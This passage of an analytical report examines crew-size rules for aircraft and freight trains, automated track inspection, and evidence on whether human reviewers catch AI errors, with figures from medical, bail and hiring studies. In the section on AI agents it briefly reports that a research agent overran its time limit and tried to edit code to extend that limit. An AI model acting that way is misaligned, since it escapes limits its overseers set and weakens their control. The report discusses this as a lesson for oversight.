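The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, took the study to mean that single-pilot flying had stalled for now, according to FLYER, an aviation magazine. Pilots' unions on both sides of the Atlantic are campaigning to keep two pilots at the controls under the slogan "Safety Starts with 2". The study supports them for now, but its conclusion depends on what current equipment can do, whereas the slogan calls for two pilots regardless of the equipment. In 1981 the union at least accepted that better conditions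 could make a third crew member unnecessary. The campaign would be more convincing if the unions specified what a machine would have to achieve before one pilot could safely be alone in cruise.

### Two people on a freight train

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor is in charge of the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with problems such as mechanical faults. Most railways still use both, but some smaller ones have cut the crew to one.

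The question of a minimum crew size became urgent in July 2013, when a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the crew size had contributed. The US Federal Railroad Administration still proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, but admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe.

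In 2019 the US Federal Railroad Administration withdrew its proposal for a minimum train crew size, citing a lack of evidence, and tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, partly because the same lack of evidence couldn't justify overriding the states. The agency proposed a new rule in 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favour. It issued the final rule in April 2024. Six railways and two trade associations then sued, and the largest rail union joined the case on the agency's side.

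The Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* on 11 August 2026. The judges asked only whether the agency had acted within its powers and explained itself reasonably, a test that strongly favours the agency. They did not decide whether two people are safer than one. The ruling is therefore the weakest of the four as an inquiry into safety, but the majority and dissenting opinions together give a good picture of the record.

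The majority pointed to four kinds of support:

- Some freight trains have grown to nearly three miles long, and the rate of accidents due to human error rose by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022.
- Six research reports described how engineers and conductors share mental work and notice each other's mistakes.
- Positive train control, a system that can stop a train before certain kinds of accident, still suffers outages and doesn't do everything a conductor does.
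- Workers and others described accidents that a second person had prevented. One former engineer recalled a conductor who ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn a small child on the track, after the horn and bell had failed.

Judge Branch, dissenting, replied that none of this linked accidents to crew size. The agency could not name one accident caused by having one person aboard a train instead of two. In 2019 it had dismissed the same six reports as an insufficient basis for a rule. Its evidence on longer trains came from 2008 to 2017, so the trend was not new and could not explain the agency's change of mind.

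The figure on human error can't show that one-person trains are worse. The largest railways already had at least two people on all their main-line trains, so much of the increase probably happened on two-person trains. A supporter of two-person crews could answer that a time of rising error is a bad time to remove someone who might catch the errors. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it isn't evidence about crew size.

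In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the agency record how many people were in the controlling cab in each accident and use the figures to assess crew size. Eight years later the agency still had no accident figures that could settle the question. The railways also produced nothing to show that crew size has no effect on safety, as the majority noted, although some had run one-person trains for years.

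The majority thought the agency shouldn't have to wait for accidents before acting. Serious rail accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, and Congress had told the agency to make safety its highest priority. The judges quoted an earlier ruling that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". That principle is sensible when regulators have good reason to expect a danger, but it would support almost any staffing rule, including a third person on every train.

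The two sides also disagreed about cost. The agency estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, not counting any second crew member's wages. It reasoned that the large railways already had two people on their trains and could apply for permission to use one. The majority accepted this, adding that the net wage cost in the 2016 estimate had been only about $2 million. Branch thought it absurd to require more labour and ignore its price. This seems the better argument, because the rule can make trains much safer only if it keeps people on them who would otherwise have gone, and those people's wages are a cost.

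The rule allows some one-person crews. After notifying the agency, small railways can keep one-person operations that they had run for at least two years and start new ones that don't carry hazardous materials. Larger railways need approval, and to get it they must show that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. Any railway that gets approval must report safety data every year, which could eventually provide the evidence the rule lacked. The railways say the standard is virtually impossible to meet. The majority dismissed this as speculation, but the agency told the court that it expects two-person crews to remain the norm.

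One-person trains under these exceptions must also have an alerter, which sounds an alarm if the engineer stops responding and then applies the brakes. This deals with much of the danger of an incapacitated engineer, because a stopped train is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so incapacitation is a much better argument for a second pilot than for a conductor. The strongest argument for a conductor is the work done outside the cab, such as setting hand brakes, separating cars to clear a blocked crossing for an ambulance, and telling firefighters what the train is carrying.

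### Machines that measure track

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, which represents the major freight railways, asked to replace some human track inspections with automated ones. Federal rules require inspectors to look over most main track twice a week. The association proposed reducing this to twice a month, along with a monthly run by a track geometry system, which measures the position of the rails from a moving vehicle. Some of these systems need no staff on board.

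The railways said the machines would find defects earlier, expose fewer inspectors to injury and free others to concentrate on riskier places. They pointed to test programmes in which geometry defects had fallen. The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, objected that machines can't find many of the defects inspectors see, and that experienced people matter most at switches, where trains change tracks.

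The large railways had run test programmes since 2018, and a working group of the agency's advisory committee met 11 times to review them but gave up in March 2024 without agreement. According to the decision letter from the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), the tests showed that more frequent machine inspection had potential safety benefits. But several railways never reduced human inspections below the legal minimum, so their tests could not show that doing so would be safe.

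The agency's safety board granted part of the request on 5 December 2025. Railways that join the scheme may inspect by eye once a week instead of twice, if they also run the machine over the main track and sidings every month. Other conditions make the permission depend on results:

- The machine must find no more than 2 geometry defects for every 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 serious ones. A railway that exceeds either limit has to return to the normal inspections on that group of lines until it is back within the limits.
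- Railways must protect trains from the most serious defects as soon as qualified staff have confirmed them, and from other geometry defects within 24 hours. The association had wanted 48 and 72 hours.
- They must report inspections, defects and derailments every month, and the agency will publish the reports with its own analysis.
- The waiver lasts five years, and a railway association that wants an extension must show that its members complied.

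In the letter, the agency also forbids railways from gaming the limits. Whether a stretch of track counts as defective depends on how fast trains may travel over it, so a railway could lower the speed limit just before a test, record fewer defects and raise the limit again without repairing anything. The agency does encourage railways to slow trains down when they know the track is in poor condition, provided that the lower limit stays until they have fixed it.

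The letter itself supports the union's objection about missed defects. The two limits count only problems with six measurements: the distance between the rails, their alignment, their height along the track, the difference in height between them, the twist in the track and the safe speed in curves. A loose bolt or a rotten tie may not affect any of these until late. The monthly machine runs also don't have to cover diverging routes and crossovers, which include much of the track the union was most worried about.

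If people inspect half as often and miss more loose bolts, a railway could still appear to meet the defect limits easily, because the monthly reports must list the defects that inspectors find but can't include the ones they miss. The agency can compare its own inspectors' findings with the railway's and pause the waiver if they differ greatly. A more direct test would be to send inspectors over a random sample of track on the old twice-weekly schedule and count the defects they find that the new arrangement missed.

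Past practice is somewhat reassuring. The Long Island Rail Road, a commuter line, has combined weekly visual inspections with quarterly machine runs under a waiver dating from the 1970s. BNSF, one of the largest freight railways, has worked under similar defect limits since 2021, and the agency reported no trouble with its response times. Neither example shows how many defects a second weekly inspection would have found.

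CSX, another large freight railway, began using the new waiver in July 2026, so a full year of its results won't be available until mid-2027. The agency intends to use first-year results to decide whether railways can reduce inspections further. It has told them that data from lines where inspectors kept inspecting at the old frequency won't count as evidence for further reductions, which corrects the main fault of the earlier tests.

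### What separated the stronger claims from the weaker ones

The pilots' union had the same kind of interest in 1981 as it has now, since each extra cockpit seat means jobs for its members or their colleagues. But the evidence for a second pilot is much better than the evidence for a third ever was, so the union's motives were a poor guide to whether either claim was right.

The stronger claims were about tasks that nothing else yet does as well as the person in that job. A second pilot notices when the first has stopped making sense, and a track inspector sees faults that the geometry system doesn't measure. Supporters of the third crew member also named useful tasks, but two pilots with better equipment could take them over. The claim for conductors falls in between. Nobody doubts that they do useful work outside the cab, but in 2019 the railway agency thought a well-planned emergency response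 could replace some of it, though it never tested this.

It also matters whether anyone has tried using a smaller crew. By 1981 two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures, enough to show that any disadvantage was probably modest. No airline has a comparable record of flights with one pilot asleep. One-person freight trains have run in the United States, but the agency didn't collect their records in a form useful for judging their safety. European railways often use a single driver, so their experience might help a little, though their freight trains are much shorter.

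The outcome of these disputes depended heavily on who bore the burden of proof. The task force asked whether safety justified adding a third person, so the union's case suffered when no clear difference was found. The accident record would not have been enough if manufacturers had been required to rule out even a 30 percent increase in crew-related accidents. The European researchers asked whether one pilot could match two, which left manufacturers with the burden of proof. If the unions had needed to prove harm, the simulator results would probably have been insufficient, since crews handled the engine fire equally well in both conditions.

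The train crew rule is the clearest case, because the decision changed while the evidence barely did. The agency proposed the rule under one president, dropped it under another and brought it back under a third. In 2019 it treated the missing statistics as a reason not to regulate, but in 2024 it regulated without them. Neither the 2026 ruling, which a union might cite, nor the 2019 withdrawal, which a railway might cite, therefore proves whether two-person crews are safer.

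Placing the burden of proof on the side that holds the information can also encourage that side to produce better evidence. Manufacturers know how their cockpit systems work, and railways know which trains had one person aboard and what went wrong on them. Unions can collect members' accounts of close calls, but they can't run the trial. Of the four decisions, the track waiver makes the best use of this, because it gives the railways something they want straight away but requires them to publish the results to keep it.

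## Whether a required human reviewer catches the machine's errors

Many of the new state rules on AI require a person to check a decision a machine has already made, such as a refused insurance claim, rather than do part of the work, as a second pilot or track inspector does. People who defend these rules on safety grounds assume that the reviewer will catch some of the machine's mistakes. Researchers can test this fairly easily by showing people machine output that contains errors and counting how many errors they notice.

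### The complaint that review protects the company

Some of the sharpest critics of mandatory human review want more control over AI. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require. The policies may even do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and answer objections by pointing to the human reviewer.

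Companies can also use token review to avoid stricter rules. European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company has a reason to add somebody who clicks "approve". European regulators say that token review doesn't count, but outsiders seldom see how long a reviewer spent on a file.

A reviewer who misses the machine's error may take the blame for it. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to the thief. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The detectives had done little to check the match, but Green argues that blaming front-line staff draws attention away from the vendor and the officials who chose the software.

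Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank and shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, but newspapers blamed human error.

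Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not Uber. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the blame was justified, though Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself for hours.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with many steps, are even harder to check. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that an overseer needs to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a failure spreads. They cite a research agent from Sakana AI that sometimes ran past its time limit and tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Someone who saw only the finished results could easily have missed that.

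None of these three critiques shows that reviewers are useless. Passi and Singh think agents will always need human oversight. Green would require an agency to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. This is close to the view that requirements for human oversight should depend on evidence.

### When a better machine makes the reviewer a hindrance

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake: letting a machine's error through, or overturning an output that was correct. Suppose the machine errs in a share *p* of cases, the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, and the reviewer wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

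*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Take a reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 2 percent of the correct outputs, and give that reviewer 10,000 cases.

| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows. Review removes about a third of the worse machine's errors but more than doubles the better machine's, because the better machine makes few errors to catch and produces thousands more correct outputs that the reviewer can spoil. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, review reduces the total only when *f* is below about 5.6 percent for a machine that errs in 10 percent of cases, and below about 0.5 percent for one that errs in 1 percent. Few professionals are that consistent; in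 Utah's prescription pilot, physicians disagreed with each other about 9 percent of the time.

Reviewers also tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered images similar to baggage scans. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Passi and Singh likewise warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

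Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, can build up over time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people came to rely more on systems that simply gave them answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the answer-giving systems later made errors, people missed even obvious ones.

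In the extreme case of nominal review, the reviewer approves everything, so *c* and *f* are both zero and the decisions are exactly as accurate as the machine's. The employer is paying the reviewer only to sign off on decisions and take the blame for errors.

The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, but often they aren't. In the second row of the table, the reviewer prevents 50 errors and causes 198. If each prevented error would have done more than about four times as much harm as each new one, the review still reduces harm, though this may not be worth the reviewer's wages. A doctor who checks prescriptions might save a patient from a fatal combination of drugs while causing some unnecessary phone calls. But an unnecessary refusal can also do serious harm, since a patient who stops taking a blood thinner while waiting for an answer could have a stroke.

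An employer can also affect whether review reduces errors overall by choosing which cases people see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. Suppose that a machine errs in 1 percent of cases, and that the 5 percent of cases it marks as doubtful contain 60 percent of its errors. The error rate among the doubtful cases is then 12 percent, and a reviewer who catches half of those errors can wrongly overturn almost 7 percent of the correct outputs among them and still remove more errors than they add.

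Sending reviewers only the cases the machine is unsure about would eliminate 95 percent of the reviewing work. Reviewers paid by the case would therefore earn more under a rule that sends them every case, even where sending only the doubtful ones would prevent more errors. They could fairly object, though, that no reviewer would then see the machine's confident mistakes.

### What happens when people check AI

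*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI.

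The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, and involving them lowered the AI's accuracy from 73 to 69 percent. They were good at identifying birds, and on that task the combination reached 90 percent, well above either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

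Those experiments mostly predate modern chatbots, but trials with doctors have given similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to a chatbot did not significantly improve 50 doctors' diagnoses, although the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than doctors using conventional resources.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both of a reviewer's error rates. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 written dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The AI alone was right 87.5 percent of the time, so accuracy was about 5 points lower when the physician had the final say.

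The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, so *c* was about 34 percent. They ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 cases that the AI got right, so *f* was about 10 percent. To break even, they would have needed to keep *f* to 4.8 percent.

Automation bias explains only part of this. In 61 of those 67 cases, the physicians had started with a wrong answer and stuck to it after seeing the right one. They gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI was wrong, apparently because the cited sources persuaded them. They gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when they thought a source supported the AI's mistake, but only 2 of 25 when they didn't. These are small numbers, and the physicians were answering exam-style questions, not treating patients.

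The AI in that study ran on a fairly weak model, chosen because a hospital could run it on its own computers. A version built on GPT-5 got 93 percent right on a larger set of similar questions. If the physicians had treated its answers as they treated the weaker model's, they would have scored about 86 percent, which is better than they did alone but 7 points worse than the GPT-5 version.

Training is the usual remedy for missed errors, but it may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. After adjustment, those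 doctors scored 14 points lower than the others. Few systems are wrong half the time, so scores would fall much less in ordinary use, but the course hadn't made the doctors reliable at catching errors.

How doctors and AI share their views seems to matter more. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 doctors and an AI assessed each case separately. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised the reasoning for each diagnosis. Doctors scored 82 percent when they went first and 85 percent when the AI did, against 75 percent with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87 percent, which was too close to the scores of doctors working with it to establish a difference.

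The two opinions weren't fully separate. When the doctor went first, the AI saw the doctor's three diagnoses before making its list, and the list included all three in 48 percent of the cases sampled, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. An employer who wants an independent second opinion also has to keep the AI from seeing the human reviewer's opinion first.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
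|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Diagnosis with separate assessments | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |

AI helped people in all four tasks. To judge a rule that requires human review, we need to know whether people also help the AI, and they clearly did so only in the bird task.

Skilled specialists can resist bad advice from an AI. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted an AI's error in only 0.2 percent of observations. The 0.2 percent is a share of all observations, including those the AI got right, so it doesn't show what share of the AI's errors the pathologists caught.

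Hiring offers the least encouraging evidence. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, asked more than 500 people to choose candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Without recommendations, they chose mostly white candidates about half the time. When the AI favoured white candidates because of their race, they did so 90 percent of the time, and they followed it just as closely when it favoured non-white candidates. Professionals may do no better, since Roval AI's *Adaptive human oversight* describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones.

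### A judge who did better than the algorithm

The best field evidence that a person can improve on a machine comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula there uses a defendant's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw the recommendation (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*).

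The judge's decision differed from the formula's recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 24 percent when the judge had. In most of these disagreements, the judge was more lenient. Following the formula alone would have produced more wrong decisions about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have done neither. A large language model also did worse than the judge. This way of counting errors treats needless bail and a dangerous release as equally bad, so someone who thought a dangerous release was much worse might prefer the formula.

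Seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge more accurate, so the formula added little to what the judge already knew. A judge at a hearing has the details of the alleged offence and can listen to the lawyers, while the formula uses nine facts about the defendant's past.

Not every judge uses that advantage well. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions elsewhere and found that about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, the judges who do better appear to be using additional information. All of these judges had the same legal authority to override the algorithm, so authority can't explain why some did better. It only allows a reviewer to act on information the machine lacks.

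Better information can also help with routine checking. Courts have to verify a plaintiff's paperwork before ruling against a defendant who never responded. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a tool that cited the evidence for its findings raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points over 204 cases and saved them time. Citations seem to have worked better here than in the dermatology study, perhaps because reviewers can usually tell from a court file whether a document is there, while a medical source can be about the right disease without supporting the answer.

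### Doctors who refuse insurance claims

Many US states expected a doctor to be involved before a health insurer refused a claim on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported how this worked at Cigna, a large American insurer. Software picked out claims in which the test didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

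At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. Cigna replied that this was simple sorting and not AI, that it applied to inexpensive tests, and that it didn't deny anyone care because patients had already had the treatment. A short review doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong. But if a simple rule could identify the claims that Cigna shouldn't pay, a doctor had little to add, and the signature was there to satisfy the requirement. Errors were also unlikely to be discovered later, since Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal.

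Several states have since passed stricter laws:

- California's 2024 law reserves decisions about medical necessity for a physician or other qualified professional. The California Medical Association sponsored it.
- Arizona's 2025 law requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgment. The Arizona Medical Association supported it.
- Texas went furthest, with its 2025 ban on even partly automated refusals.
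- Washington's 2026 law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit, according to Khan.

Medical associations have an unusual interest in human review. Most of their members treat patients and lose income when an insurer refuses to pay, while the reviewing work goes to the insurers' own doctors. The associations therefore have reason to want reviews that overturn refusals, and little reason to accept nominal ones. This puts them on the patient's side of each dispute, but they also gain when insurers pay for unnecessary care, at the expense of everyone who pays premiums.

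When humans review only the software's refusals, they can approve care it refused but can't take away care it approved. Wrongly reversing a refusal costs the insurer money, which is less harmful than a wrong refusal that leaves someone untreated. A reviewer who is wrong fairly often could therefore still do more good than harm. A regulator can't enforce a legal requirement for independent judgment without seeing how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

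### Technology firms ask for an exemption

Technology companies, like human reviewers, can benefit when the law gives weight to human involvement. *US states debate 'human in the loop' exemption in proposed AI legislation* (Miller, 2025) reports that these companies and their lobbyists were pressing states to exempt AI systems with a human in the loop from new rules. They argued that the exemption would encourage compliance and innovation, while consumer advocates warned that it could help companies escape regulation.

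When a law exempts companies from its other requirements if they use a human reviewer, they have a reason to hire a reviewer, but not necessarily a good one. A company saves the same compliance costs whether the reviewer catches half of the errors or none, and the cheapest reviewer is one who agrees quickly. Companies and reviewers might therefore both support the exemption, even if they'd disagree about how many reviewers to hire and how long each case should take.

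New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to get a bias audit only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion, and the city's 2023 rules define that narrowly. Researchers looked at 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided that it didn't cover them because of their human recruiters, a decision that employers who want to avoid an audit can make for themselves.

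California's privacy regulator has tried to close this gap. After businesses objected to a broader draft, it limited its 2025 rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. But to count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions are sensible and match what helped in the experiments, but they don't require anyone to measure whether the person catches errors.

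Companies also gain public goodwill from having a human involved. In an experiment reported in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), applicants chose between hypothetical hiring processes. They were about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a human made the decision, a larger effect than that of a right of appeal or a bias audit. People may reasonably want a human to decide for reasons other than accuracy, such as dignity. But applicants can't see whether the recruiter read their file, so a nominal reviewer may earn the company as much goodwill as a careful one.

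### What workers ask for instead

Unions and their allies know that human review can exist in name only. They want reviewers to have the right to override the machine, enough time to use that right, and protection from blame. The evidence supports some of these demands more than others.

Reviewers who might otherwise be punished for disagreeing with the machine need a right to override it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where the employer measures how many cases each person completes. But this right also makes it easier to overturn correct outputs. The dermatologists were free to reject the AI's answers, and they rejected too many correct ones.

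Information separate from the machine's output is probably the most valuable protection, and California's law on dismissals comes closest to requiring it because it demands corroboration. Corroboration takes time, which is presumably why employers dislike it. It also creates more paid work than glancing at a screen does, so workers benefit from the same requirement that the evidence supports, at least while the software makes a fair number of mistakes.

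Protection from blame is harder to get right. Nurses who will be blamed for departing from the software have a reason to follow it even when it looks wrong, while those who will be blamed only for missing its errors have a reason to overrule it whenever they are in doubt. Protecting nurses from all blame removes both pressures, but also some of the incentive to be careful. A better rule might protect anyone who followed a reasonable procedure and leave the developer and the employer liable for the rest, which is roughly how Passi and Singh would divide responsibility.

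Working closely with a machine can make blame harder to assign. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish a person who can only stop the machine, one who makes a single choice at the end, and one whom the machine consults throughout. With a route planner, for example, a driver might accept or reject one route, pick from several, or help to plan the journey from the start. They think the last arrangement has the most potential for safety, but it also makes it hardest to say afterwards whose decision it was.

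Employers could measure what share of errors their reviewers catch by planting known errors among the real cases. Airports already do this with baggage scanners, which occasionally show the operator a bag with a fictitious weapon. Employers could also plant correct cases to measure how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. Workers would have good reason to worry that managers might use individual scores to discipline them. A union could address that worry by asking employers to pool results across the team, and could then use those results to show a legislature how many errors its members catch.

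## How far organised opposition delays automation

Unions and professions can keep people in a job for years without anyone counting the errors those people catch. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because a technology spreads through a country only once, and nobody can see how fast it would have spread without opposition. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn looked for the effect indirectly.

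### Twenty technologies in 23 countries

Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, used data on 20 technologies in 23 countries over about two centuries. They had no record of how hard anyone lobbied, so they reasoned from the idea that an industry fights a new technology only if it has something to lose. For example, railways threatened canal owners, but a country without navigable rivers had no canal owners to object.

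If lobbying matters, political institutions that make it easy should slow the adoption of technologies with a close older rival more than those without one. Comin and Hobijn found that the independence of legislators, the effectiveness of courts, the level of democracy and the presence of military rule each had a significantly larger effect when the new technology had an older rival. Bad governance might slow the adoption of every technology, but that wouldn't explain the extra delay for technologies that threatened an existing industry.

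The paper calls the effects "quantitatively important". But it compares countries and types of technology, so it doesn't show how many years opposition delays any particular machine.

The 2006 draft by Comin and Hobijn also contains a small model of the bargain between an old industry and a legislature. Legislators put up a barrier if

*C* ≥ 2*b*(1 − *β*) + *S*

Here *C* is the industry's contribution, *b* is the value to legislators of a period in office, *β* is lower when the barrier puts their seats at risk, and *S* is the cost of getting past courts and other checks. Suppose *b* is 10, *β* is 0.9 and *S* is 1. The industry then has to contribute 3, which is worthwhile if the delay brings in profits of 5. If voters care more and *β* drops to 0.6, the required contribution rises to 9 and the industry gives up.

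In the model, a barrier can stop a technology that is only slightly better than the old one, but people adopt a much better technology despite the extra cost. The barriers are also temporary, but Comin and Hobijn assumed this because it matched their reading of history, so their work can't prove that opposition always gives way eventually. The lobbies they had in mind were also producers with profits to spend, while a union's main assets are votes and the ability to strike.

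### The fireman on a diesel locomotive

The fireman on a steam locomotive shovelled coal and tended the fire, work that diesels did not require. American railways began to run diesels on fast passenger trains in the early 1930s, and in October 1936 the firemen's union demanded a fireman on every type of locomotive. The railways accepted most of this demand in February 1937.

The concession cost the railways very little at the time. They then had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, according to figures they later gave to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), a panel appointed by President Reagan. Six of the nine railways on the negotiating committee owned no diesels. By 1960 diesels had replaced steam, so the rule applied to nearly every train.

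The railways spent the next 25 years trying to get out of it:

- In 1950 the union went on strike for six days to get a second fireman on main-line diesels. It didn't get one, but a new agreement kept the first.
- In February 1962 a presidential commission reported after 13 months of work and 96 days of hearings. It found that thousands of firemen were "not essential to the safety or efficiency of railroad operations".
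- In August 1963 Congress ordered binding arbitration to prevent a national rail strike, which it had never done before, according to Emergency Board No. 177's *PEB 177 Report*. The arbitrators ruled that November that few jobs, if any, needed a fireman for safety. They still let the union keep 10 percent of freight and yard jobs in each district.
- In 1972 the two sides agreed to keep a pool of firemen, mainly as trainee engineers, but no longer required one on any particular freight train.
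- In 1985 the firemen's committees rejected a deal that could have ended the job, by 46 votes to 43. Reagan's panel recommended that September that the job should end as the remaining firemen left it, and the union and the railways settled on those lines at the end of October.

The job therefore lasted 22 years after arbitrators had judged it unnecessary, which the panel called a tribute to the union's bargaining. But most of the jobs went sooner. About 30,000 were at stake in 1963, and the railways removed some 18,000 firemen in the two years that the award was in force. When it expired, the courts let those cuts stand but stopped further ones. By 1985 only about 5,000 jobs were left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The last firemen kept their jobs for at least 25 years after the end of steam, but more than half of the jobs had gone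 after about six.

The railways also compensated firemen for the cuts. Under the award, firemen with up to two years' service got severance pay. The railways could move those with two to ten years to a comparable job, with guaranteed earnings for five years. Most of those with more than ten years could keep their jobs.

In 1985 the union still argued that firemen made running repairs, kept a lookout and formed the pool from which engineers came. The arbitrators had accepted one safety concern, that a yard engine could run away if its only operator collapsed. To prevent this, they required a working dead-man control, which stops the engine if the operator lets go, before a yard engine could run without a fireman (*Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.*, D.C. Cir. 1969).

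### Driverless trucks in California

California allowed driverless cars on its streets but banned driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Its Department of Motor Vehicles began drafting rules for trucks in 2021, according to FreightWaves' *Teamsters suit tests California's driverless truck rules*. In January 2023, before the rules were finished, more than 100 members of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, joined the launch of a bill to require a human driver in every self-driving semitruck. Fortune (2023) reported that union leaders talked mostly about public safety, and that unions had considerably more influence over legislators, whose campaigns they funded heavily, than over the department.

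The bill, AB 316, would have required a trained operator in the cab until the DMV had reported on safety and jobs and the legislature had approved a change. That would have taken until about 2029 at the earliest. The bill passed by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023, saying the DMV already had the powers it needed. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, a year later.

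The unions lost both times but still got much of the delay they wanted, because the old ban stayed in force while the California DMV wrote new rules. The agency's timeline shows three public comment periods between April 2025 and February 2026. It lifted the ban on 28 April 2026. The new rules, described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require a truck company to test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one. The company must also submit a structured argument that its vehicles are safe before it can apply to operate commercially.

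On 5 August 2026 the Teamsters sued to have the rules repealed. Days later California issued its first permits for self-driving trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak, with a safety driver still behind the wheel (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The lawsuit hasn't stopped the DMV from processing applications.

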